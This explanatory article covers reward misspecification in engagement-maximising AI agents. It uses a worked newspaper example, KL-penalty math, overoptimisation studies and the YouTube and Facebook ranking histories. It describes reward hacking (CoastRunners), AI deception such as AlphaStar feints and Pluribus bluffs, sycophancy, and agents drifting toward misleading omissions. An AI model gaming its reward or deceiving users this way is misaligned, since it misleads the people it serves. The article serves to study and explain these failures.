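# Reward misspecification in AI agents that maximise engagement: how the wrong objective produces misleading content

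## What does it mean to give an AI agent the wrong reward?

Reward misspecification is a fault in the goal of an AI system. Developers choose a number they can measure and train the system to raise it, but the behaviour that raises it most differs from the behaviour they wanted. The fault is especially relevant to news and advice because companies often base the number on audience behaviour such as clicks, watch time and return visits. A system can increase clicks by telling people something useful, but also by alarming them, flattering them or leaving them with a false belief.

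In an invented example, an AI system writes social media posts about a local newspaper's articles, and each post's score is the number of clicks it gets. One article reports that the water utility tested 200 homes and found lead above the legal limit in three of them, all on one street with old pipes. The system writes a post about the article, the newspaper publishes the post, and some readers click on it.

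### Agent, policy, reward, proxy

The post-writer is an *agent*, an AI system that chooses outputs or actions to score well on an objective. Its *autonomy* is how much it does without human approval. An editor may approve every post or none, but the scoring rule stays the same. The agent's *policy*, here a language model, is the rule that sets how likely it is to produce each possible output. The *reward* is the number that training or selection pushes the agent to increase.

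Suppose the editor wants readers to learn what the tests found. That is hard to measure, whereas the platform reports clicks within minutes. Clicks therefore serve as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designer wants. Proxies can form a chain, each standing in for the next. Meta, which owns Facebook, trained a model to write advertising copy with click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the target. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* that click-through rate is itself a proxy for purchases, which happen too rarely to give a steady signal.

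*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) defines *engagement* as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like or a comment, together with continuous measures such as watch time. *User approval* is an explicit rating by the person who received the content, such as a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer. A click doesn't necessarily show approval, since the user may only have been curious. Social media companies tune their feeds towards session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention that they can sell to advertisers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

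### Ranking, selecting and training

A reward can act on content at different points, and the post about the lead tests may pass through all of them.

A feed ranks posts that already exist. The platform's software predicts what each user is most likely to engage with and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top, which determines how many people see the newspaper's post. Platforms have a strong commercial incentive to rank this way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods, and that those users spent substantially less time on the service. The ordinary feeds in those comparisons also used signals other than predicted engagement, so the whole difference can't be attributed to engagement ranking.

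*Selecting* happens earlier. The agent writes five drafts, and a procedure such as an A/B test keeps the one with the best score. An A/B test shows each version to a randomly chosen group of readers and compares the results. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference must come from the wording. Selection changes only what reaches the public, not the language model, but wording alone can still matter a great deal. *Clickbait?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) cites two *New York Times* headlines for the same story. "$2 Billion Worth of Free Media for Trump" drew almost three times as many readers as "Measuring Trump's Media Dominance".

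*Training* changes the policy, which affects every draft the agent writes afterwards. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers give a model example inputs paired with good outputs and adjust it until it produces similar outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs without needing example answers, each output gets a score, and an update makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Waiting for real readers to score every draft would take too long, so developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict human ratings or behaviour, and use its prediction as the reward.

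Meta's advertising model illustrates the whole sequence. An advertiser types an ad, the model offers variations, and the advertiser picks up to five versions to run. The earlier version of the model was trained only by supervised fine-tuning, on ads that contractors or a larger model had rewritten under instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". The new version is called AdLlama. To train it, Jiang and colleagues used past campaigns in which advertisers had tried several texts with the same image and target audience. They paired the texts, marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred, and trained a reward model on the pairs. They then used RL to train the language model to write texts that the reward model scored highly, with one penalty for straying too far from the starting model and another for length, because the texts tended to grow too long.

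The team compared the two versions in a ten-week A/B test on 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024. Click-through rate rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (p = 0.03), and advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations. The result is good evidence that training on past clicks produces text that earns more clicks. The team did not measure whether the text became less accurate, and the limitations they discuss include creativity, tone and the variety of ads on the platform, but not accuracy. *RELATE* (2026) presents another ad-writing model, from outside Meta, that is trained with RL directly on online performance, with a reward that combines conversion rate, creative quality and diversity.

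### Misspecification, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

People use these terms almost interchangeably, which hides a useful distinction between a fault, a behaviour and a tendency.

*Reward misspecification* is a fault in the objective itself, so it exists before any training begins. A reward is misspecified when its maximum differs from what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test, which requires the reward to rank outputs in the same order as the designer's true objective would. The newspaper's reward fails this test. If an accurate post about the lead tests would draw 20 clicks per thousand views and a misleading one 50 (again, illustrative figures), a reward based on clicks would wrongly rank the misleading post higher.

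*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the reward while failing the purpose the reward was meant to serve. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard example, an agent they trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle, timing each pass to hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20% higher than human players.

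The learning itself worked in that case. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute such behaviour to the task specification rather than the RL algorithm. They add that a better algorithm can make matters worse, since it may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally define a proxy as hackable if some change of policy would raise its value while lowering the value of the true reward. A hackable proxy may still do no harm in a given case, because the agent may never reach such a policy. How likely it is to do so depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how far training or selection moves the agent from its starting behaviour in pursuit of reward.

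*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop working well once people make it their target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him in its account of how optimisation magnifies small errors in a goal. Clicks on local news may track usefulness fairly well at first, since people click on stories that affect them, but the link weakens as training favours whatever else attracts a click. Wang and colleagues explain that in language models, a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were scarce in the data behind the score, for which the score is a poor guide to quality.

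Xu and colleagues reported an extreme case. They wanted a model to write headlines that catch attention, so they trained a scorer to tell headlines that had attracted many comments from bland ones written by a summarising model. The scorer was right 65% of the time on a human-labelled test set, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used RL to train the headline writer to maximise this score, one of the headlines it produced was (in translation) "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction", which the scorer rated 0.99996 out of 1.

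Few readers would click on that, so the scorer was a poor guide to what attracts people. The newspaper has a different problem, which even a perfect click predictor would not fix, because what attracts people is not always what informs them. Xu and colleagues addressed their own problem by combining RL with imitation of existing headlines, and human judges then rated 60.8% of the model's headlines sensational. The evaluation covered sensationalism, fluency and word overlap with reference headlines, but it did not check claims against the articles, so it cannot show whether the more attractive headlines were also less true.

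### False, misleading, sensational, sycophantic

*Misleading content* leaves its audience with a false belief, whether through falsehood, exaggeration or omission. That makes it a matter of what readers end up believing, and neither the tone of a post nor the truth of its separate sentences settles the question. Four possible posts about the lead tests show how the categories cross:

| Post (illustrative) | False statement? | Sensational? | Misleading? |
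|---|---|---|---|
| "Utility finds lead above the limit in 3 of 200 homes tested, all on one street" | No | No | No |
| "Three families on one street turned on the tap. Out came lead." | No | Yes | No |
| "Utility tests find lead above the legal limit in residents' tap water" | No | No | Yes |
| "Lead in EVERY home the utility tested" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third post is sober and entirely true, but its omission will probably lead a reader across town to conclude that the problem is general. The omission matters more because, as *Examining the Role of Clickbait Headlines to Engage Readers* (2019) notes, people skim headlines and even share articles they have not read in full. That project planned to use the second kind of post for good, by writing clickbait-style headlines for reliable health information. Some sensational ways of getting attention put accuracy at more risk than others.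 *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) lists several engagement mechanisms, of which curiosity and emotional triggers can work without distorting the facts, but exaggeration usually cannot.

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. If a reader claims that the utility has been poisoning the whole city for years, when only one street was affected, an agent that answers that the reader was right all along is being sycophantic. The same answer to a reader who had correctly named the street would be plain agreement. Whether an answer is sycophantic therefore depends on who receives it, unlike whether it is false. Sycophancy develops most readily when the agent is rewarded for user approval, and people can approve of flawed answers. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, who study AI incentives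 with causal diagrams, give the example of a person who rates a summary highly because it sounds credible, although it leaves out key points.

### Deception without intent

The post-writer can learn to mislead readers without intending to, and without a plan or any representation of what they believe. The language model varies its wording from post to post, and some versions happen to leave out "3 of 200". Readers who fear for their own water click on those versions more often. An update makes that kind of wording slightly more likely, and after many updates the agent regularly drops the figures that would reassure people.

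*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. This definition avoids the question of whether machines have beliefs. The traditional definition of lying does not fit this case because it requires a speaker who believes a statement is false and intends the listener to accept it. The paper's examples include AlphaStar, a *StarCraft II* program that sent troops to one place to distract from an attack elsewhere, and Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed human players into folding. Neither the feint nor the bluff involved a false statement, but both helped the programs win games, which is what their developers had trained them to do.

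The word "systematically" excludes ordinary error. A post-writer that occasionally misreads a number, in no particular direction, produces falsehoods without deceiving anyone in this sense. "As a means" is harder to apply. The definition clearly covers a reader who clicks because the post has made her think her own tap water is unsafe, since her false belief led to the agent's reward. Another reader may form the same belief but scroll past without clicking, in which case his false belief is a by-product that brought the agent no reward. Both readers have seen misleading content, which is the broader category and the one that matters to a newspaper worried about what its readers now think.

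Park and colleagues argue that the risk of deception lies in a system's pattern of behaviour, whichever theory of machine minds turns out to be right. This is their answer to the objection critics may raise that deception without intent is only a metaphor. Work on reward hacking similarly attributes the gap between proxy and quality, which widens with optimisation pressure, to the proxy rather than the optimiser's intent. Manipulation is harder to establish under one common definition, which requires influence to be intentional and covert. Ward and colleagues argue that content recommenders can meet even that definition, because changing a user's mood or preferences is one way to obtain more engagement, though they consider it unclear whether current systems do so.

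If a wrong reward is defined by a pattern of behaviour, a single misleading post isn't enough to prove that the reward is wrong, because the post could be an accident. To show that the click reward is at fault, we would need evidence that the agent's posts mislead more often after training on clicks than before, or more often than the posts of a similar agent with a different reward.

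## Why would maximising engagement produce misleading content?

Training an agent to maximise clicks will make its posts more misleading if misleading posts earn more clicks than accurate ones. How much more misleading they become depends on how often the agent misled readers before training, how many extra clicks misleading posts earn, and how far training lets the agent move from its starting behaviour.

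### How a small advantage grows

Developers who train a language model with RL want a high reward, but they usually also want the model to stay close to the version they started from, which already writes fluent text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the two aims as a single quantity to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

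Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over the outputs that the trained agent produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀. A high β keeps the agent close to its old behaviour. With a low β, the penalty barely limits changes that increase reward.

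Making an output x more likely brings in its reward, r(x), but costs β × log(π(x)/π₀(x)), plus a constant that is the same for every output. At the best policy, reward minus cost must be equal for all outputs. Otherwise the total would improve if a little probability moved from an output with a low net gain to one with a high net gain. Solving for π(x) gives:

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The probability of an output after training is its probability before training, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward and divided by a constant, Z, that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same result formally, with a Lagrange multiplier. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to control theory.

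Suppose that 2% of the newspaper agent's posts are misleading before training, and that each earns Δ more reward than an accurate one. (The numbers here and in the worked examples below are illustrative.) Z cancels when we divide the probability of a misleading post by the probability of an accurate one, so training multiplies the odds of a misleading post by exp(Δ/β). The odds start at 2 to 98, or about 0.020. If Δ/β = 1, they rise 2.7-fold to 0.055, and about 5.3% of posts are misleading. If Δ/β = 3, they rise 20-fold to 0.41, and about 29% of posts are misleading.

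The formula has no term for truth or intent, so false posts spread in this example because they get more clicks, not because anyone asked for falsehood. Posts that mention a street name would spread at the same rate if they had the same advantage in clicks. Only the ratio of the advantage Δ to the penalty strength β matters, so a slight advantage under a weak penalty can have the same effect as a large advantage under a strong one.

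The share of misleading posts after training also depends on the share before training. If 0.1% of posts were misleading at the start, Δ/β = 3 would raise the share to just 2%. Careful supervised fine-tuning on accurate posts therefore offers some protection, but strong optimisation can undo this, because an increase of 2.3 in Δ/β cancels a tenfold cut in the starting odds. An output with a starting probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but a language model gives almost any fluent sentence some small probability.

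Real training only approximates this formula. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the output or outputs with the highest reward. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent. They treat this collapse as a separate problem from a wrong reward, since it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose 2% of the agent's drafts are misleading, and the newspaper tests several drafts of each post and keeps the one with the most clicks. With five drafts, the chance that at least one is misleading is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With 50 drafts, it is 64%. If a misleading draft always won the test, 9.6% or 64% of the published posts would be misleading. The real shares would be lower because chance variation in clicks would sometimes let an accurate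 draft win.

### Why misleading posts often earn more

The argument so far depends on Δ being positive. One reason to expect this is that a writer who can ignore the facts can choose any wording available to an accurate writer, and many others. The most clickable post such a writer can produce is therefore at least as clickable as any accurate one.

This claim is about the best post of each kind, and the average can behave differently. Suppose that rewards for both kinds follow a bell curve, and that misleading posts earn 0.5 *less* than accurate ones on average but vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 rather than 1. Most misleading posts then do poorly, but a few do very well. With β = 2, the formula gives a slight fall in the misleading share, from 2% to 1.8%. With β = 0.5, the share rises to 8.4%, because stronger optimisation gives much more weight to the few posts that do very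 well. A newspaper that checked only the average clicks of misleading posts would miss this increase.

A second reason is that surprise and outrage draw reactions, and it is easier to be surprising when the story doesn't have to be true. The best-known evidence is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which followed about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017. Vosoughi and colleagues classified the stories as true or false using verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, which agreed with each other at least 95% of the time. False stories spread farther and faster than true ones in every category, and most of all in politics. After they controlled for many other factors, they found that people were 70% more likely to retweet false news than true news. The top 1% of false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people,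 while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000.

The false stories were also more novel than the true ones, and people replied to them with more fear, disgust and surprise. Automated accounts sped up the spread of true and false news equally, so the team attributed the difference to human choices. An AI agent's reward for its posts would come from the same kind of human choices.

*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) analysed 563,312 messages about three divisive political issues. Each additional word with both moral and emotional meaning was associated with 20% more sharing, so three such words would be associated with about 73% more. The effect was stronger within liberal and conservative networks than between them. PsyPost's *study moral emotional messages were especially contagious for conservatives in 2016* reports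 a later study by Brady that found a larger effect among conservatives than among liberals. The advantage of outrage therefore depends on the audience, so Δ is not a fixed property of a post. The 2017 study did not compare true messages with false ones. It supports the claim that emotional wording spreads, which gives an agent a reason to exaggerate only when the plain facts aren't moving enough.

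Later work qualifies the finding about false news. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) discusses a 2021 analysis by Juul and colleagues, which concluded that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in "infectiousness", or how readily people pass them on. This is compatible with a positive Δ, which is a difference in how readily people react. The 2022 paper adds that people who share a false story may not believe it and may be pursuing social goals, as people do when they gossip. A high share count is therefore poor evidence of how many people a story has misled.

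Other findings cast doubt on the size of the difference. The Twitter sample contained only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, and true stories that attract a fact-check may differ from ordinary news. *Combating fake news by empowering fact-checked news spread via topology-based interventions* (2021) cites research that compared reliable with questionable sources, rather than true with false stories, and found no difference in how their information spread. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that false content in Chile took two hours to reach the size that true content reached in six, but several of its comparisons between true and false content were not statistically significant.

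*Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* examined 60 million tweets around the 2017 French presidential election. Only 4,888 of them, or about 0.008%, shared links to known fake news, yet people shared each fake story almost four times as often as each debunking article. Debunking articles are not a fair sample of true news, so this ratio is weak evidence about true stories in general. Both findings can hold because each false story can be shared far more often while false stories still make up a tiny share of all tweets, if there are few of them.

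The evidence makes a positive Δ plausible for contested political news on social media, but doesn't establish one for every topic or audience. All of these studies measured sharing, while the newspaper's agent is rewarded for clicks.

### What happens to accuracy when the reward leaves it out

Maximising engagement can reduce accuracy even when misleading posts have no special appeal, because accuracy uses up scarce resources such as space. A headline has room for perhaps a dozen words, and a detail like "3 of 200 homes" takes up four of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states this idea as a theorem.

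In one model of reward misspecification, the designer cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but a constraint limits how much of them can exist at once. The agent's reward covers some of these attributes and omits at least one. The agent keeps changing the world to increase its reward. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could reduce one a little further and gain some reward in exchange.

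Their own example is a content recommender. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. We can fill in some illustrative numbers:

- At the start, revenue and engagement quality are at 2 each, and diversity and well-being are at about 6.8 each. Total value is 17.6.
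- Optimisation raises the two rewarded attributes, and at first everyone benefits. When all four stand at 5, total value reaches 20, the highest possible.
- The reward keeps rising after that point. It peaks when revenue and engagement quality are at 7.1 each and, if zero is the lowest possible value, diversity and well-being are at 0. Total value is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which such a loss becomes unlimited. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each attribute brings diminishing returns relative to the resources it requires. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the reward must be able to fall very low. Optimising any fixed, incomplete reward for long enough then lowers total value below any given level, whatever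 algorithm the agent uses.

The assumption that optimisation continues for long enough is demanding, since developers eventually stop training. Accuracy also has a minimum, because a post can't be less accurate than completely false. The first result, that omitted attributes fall to their minimum, is therefore more relevant to a newspaper. It also assumes that the omitted attribute has no influence on the reward.

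Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent the loss. If the agent can hold all the omitted attributes constant, any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain. The designer can also keep revising the reward to cover whatever currently matters most, provided that the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources. For example, a newspaper could train its agent on clicks for a week, check the posts for accuracy and then change the reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to contracts, which also can't cover every eventuality, and argues that misspecification is a fundamental problem, not just a result of poor engineering.

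### Could a better proxy be safe?

A proxy is unhackable if raising it never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no proxy, however easy to measure, is unhackable if the agent can adopt any policy, including policies that choose at random between outputs. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

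The result is surprising because a proxy can rank every individual post correctly and still fail. Take three posts with these illustrative scores:

| Post | Clicks | True value to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and accurate | 50 | 10 |
| Dull and accurate | 20 | 9 |
| Misleading | 10 | 0 |

Clicks put the three posts in the right order, but they can still rank agents wrongly. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the clear post and the misleading one averages 30 clicks and a value to readers of 5, while an agent that always writes the dull post gets 20 clicks and a value of 9. The worse agent gets more clicks because clicks exaggerate how much better the clear post is than the dull one. To be safe, a proxy must get the sizes of the differences right as well as the order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that considering only agents that already score well on the proxy doesn't help.

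Safe proxies do exist when the agent has a finite list of policies to choose from. The paper's example is a robot that can clean or not clean each of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no plan that scores higher on those two rooms is worse for the house as a whole. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because cleaning only the attic would score higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. Choosing among five finished drafts is also a finite choice, so some imperfect proxy would be safe for it, but clicks may not be that proxy. A language model in training can shift its probabilities by any small amount, which puts it much closer to the case where safe proxies don't exist.

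Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since a hackable proxy need not do any harm. Under the more practical definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the designer's starting policy. If nearly every proxy is hackable in the strict sense, the practical question is how far an agent can optimise one before its true reward falls below that of the starting policy.

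### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

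The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted to the data. The gold score R then followed these curves:

- for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score: R = d(a − b·d)
- for RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

In both curves, a captures the early gain and b the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, so optimising too far can cancel the whole benefit. The RL curve declines more gently. The team fitted the best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000 and used it to predict the results up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

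Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score achievable at a given distance from the starting model. It acted like stopping training early, so β in the earlier formula can be read loosely as a measure of how soon training stops. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

More data helps only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. A plain logarithm fitted their main results almost as well. The pattern held for both best-of-n sampling and the exponential formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in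 Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve also describes methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

These experiments concern errors in *learning* what raters prefer. The newspaper's main problem is a mismatch between the ratings and what people really want. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they could not capture this mismatch.

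The exponential formula shows that the same rise and fall can occur with perfect predictions. Suppose that the agent starts with 88% plain accurate posts, 10% vivid accurate posts and 2% misleading posts. Their rewards in clicks are 0, 1 and 1.5, and their true values to readers are 1, 3 and −1. All the numbers are illustrative:

| Optimisation pressure (1/β) | Vivid accurate posts | Misleading posts | Average reward | Average value to readers |
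|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 0.13 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 22% | 7% | 0.33 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 37% | 20% | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 43% | 38% | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 38% | 56% | 1.22 | 0.64 |

At first the agent mostly replaces plain posts with vivid, accurate ones, and readers benefit. Misleading posts are multiplying too, but there are few of them early on. By the fourth row they have pulled average reader value below where it started, and from that point *Correlated Proxies* would call this reward hacking. An editor who watched only the first half of the process would see clicks and reader value both rise, and would have good reason to think clicks were a sound reward.

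*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) presents a mathematical model of human creators who compete for engagement. The creators invest in both quality and tricks such as clickbait, so the two are correlated, as they are in data from Twitter. In some versions of the model, users end up worse off than they would be with random recommendations.

Optimising a proxy doesn't always lower quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, as a proxy is optimised harder, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates the true reward of every output by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that optimisation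 selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from simulated errors. Mistakes about the highest-scoring outputs did little harm under light optimisation but caused a collapse under heavy optimisation, while a proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly did nearly as well as a perfect one.

### When the same optimisation makes posts more accurate

If Δ is negative, maximising engagement reduces misleading content, even if nobody asks the agent to be accurate. With Δ/β = −1, the agent's share of misleading posts falls from 2% to 0.7%, and with Δ/β = −3 it falls to 0.1%.

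Readers who notice errors and stop reading can make Δ negative. Suppose, as before, that an accurate post draws 20 clicks per thousand views and a misleading one draws 50. Suppose also that every reader who clicks and later discovers the deception leaves for good, and that the newspaper loses 40 future clicks for each reader who leaves. The misleading post gains 30 extra clicks at once but loses 2,000 future clicks if all 50 readers find out, so it yields fewer clicks overall than the accurate post if more than 1.5% of them do. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, accuracy is then no longer an omitted attribute, because it affects the reward through the readers who leave.

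This protection works only if readers can discover the error, connect it to the newspaper and go elsewhere. The reward must also cover a long enough period to include their departure. If the agent's score is the number of clicks in the first hour, Δ is still +30 in training, even while the newspaper is losing readers. And because strong optimisation favours the most successful posts of each kind, the penalty must apply to the misleading posts that would otherwise be hits, as well as to the average ones.

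The requirements are easiest to meet for claims that readers soon test, such as a weekend weather forecast or a shop's opening hours. They are harder to meet for claims about lead in tap water, which nobody can see or taste, and harder still for omissions. A reader who sees "Lead in EVERY home the utility tested" may come across the real figure and feel cheated. But if the post says only that the utility found lead in residents' tap water, it contains nothing false, and the reader may never learn what it left out.

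If readers punish only the errors they can detect, training will therefore change the kind of misleading content as well as the amount. Suppose 1% of the agent's posts are openly false and 1% mislead by omission, and readers' reactions give the false ones a Δ of −1 and the omissions a Δ of +1. With β = 1/3, open falsehoods fall to 0.04% of posts, while misleading omissions grow to 17%. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements would wrongly conclude that training on clicks had made the agent more honest.

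## What happened when social media feeds were ranked by engagement?

Social media feeds are the longest-running test of engagement as a reward. YouTube, Facebook and Twitter (now X) have used it for years to rank people's posts and videos. The ranking software did not create content, but it can still change what people make, because creators who depend on views for income learn which kinds of content get viewed.

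Many studies of feeds measure *divisive* content, meaning posts that express anger or hostility towards another group. Such posts can be accurate, so evidence that a feed promotes hostility doesn't establish that it promotes falsehood. The evidence on hostility is stronger than the evidence on falsehood, and in one large experiment hostility and falsehood moved in opposite directions.

### How YouTube replaced clicks with watch time

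Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails (the still images that advertise videos), because a viewer who felt cheated and left after ten seconds had already clicked. YouTube executive Laura Lee said the company changed the ranking signal after looking for ways to stop creators from gaming the system, according to Digital Trends' *YouTube's 'Time Watched' signal was implemented because of misleading thumbnail previews*.

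The new reward was watch time. YouTube explained in a blog post that it now favoured videos that lengthened a viewer's whole session, including whatever the viewer watched next. It warned creators that shortening videos so that more people finished them would not help, and that padding them might not either. The company reported an immediate rise in the time people spent watching, but some creators lost much of their audience. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow told Business Insider that one man phoned to complain that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow described the videos as misleading, but admitted that the word was his own.

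These are the company's own accounts, and they include no count of misleading videos before and after the change. The mechanism is still plausible, at least for deceptions that viewers notice. Someone who clicks on a promised celebrity interview and finds a slideshow leaves within seconds, so the video gets a click but little watch time.

This check does not catch an entirely false video that delivers what its title promises. Someone who spends 40 minutes on a gripping film about a miracle cure does not feel cheated, and their viewing adds 40 minutes to the film's score. YouTube reasoned in its blog post that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. That may be so, but their satisfaction does not show whether they now believe something untrue.

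In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Unlike the move to watch time, this required the company to judge what a video contained. A few months later, Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube executives had begun discussing whether to reward content using a rubric for responsibility. The company would not say whether it had abandoned watch time. If it had not, a misleading video that the classifiers missed would still have been rewarded in full for its watch time.

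### What Facebook's formula rewarded

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over posts that people only read or watched. Its software predicted how a user might respond to each post, multiplied each prediction by a weight, and added up the results. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that a like was worth one point, while each of the five emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") had been worth five since 2017. Facebook gave reactions the extra weight because posts that drew many of them tended to keep people on Facebook.

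Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the article's title singles out anger, although all five reactions had the same weight. The objection is fair. The fault was that Facebook counted an angry reaction in a post's favour even when the user meant the opposite, not that it set out to reward anger. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. Users who did so unknowingly signalled that they wanted more posts like those.

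Facebook later reduced the weight in steps. It cut the angry reaction to four points in 2018, as The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* recounts, then cut reactions to one and a half points, and finally set the angry reaction to zero. Suppose that the newspaper publishes a sober post about the lead tests, which gets 120 likes, and an enraging one, which gets 40 likes and 60 angry reactions. (These counts are illustrative, and they stand in for the predictions that Facebook would use.) The scores would change as follows:

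| Points for an angry reaction | Sober post | Enraging post |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 340 |
| 4 | 120 | 280 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 130 |
| 0 | 120 | 40 |

Fewer people respond to the enraging post, yet it wins until the last step, whether or not it is true.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the 2018 formula also gave five points to a reshare without added text and 30 to a "significant" comment. Ten such comments from furious readers would earn the enraging post 300 points, as much as its 60 angry reactions earned at their original weight. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero therefore removed only one of the ways anger could raise a post's score.

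One Facebook employee had warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible. By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* specifies that the misinformation concerned civic matters and health, including vaccines. *Reason* points out that anger can also be justified, for example at a video of police abuse. Giving angry reactions less weight reduces the reach of such videos as well as that of false content.

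When Facebook set the weight on the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, according to Nieman Lab (2021). *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short commentary on the leaked documents, adds that the change had no effect on engagement. This evidence is unusually direct because the company changed one term of the reward and then looked at the content. But the evidence became public through press accounts of leaked documents, and those accounts don't say how large the reductions were. If engagement did hold steady, the extra weight on anger had exposed users to more misinformation without increasing engagement, the company's own goal.

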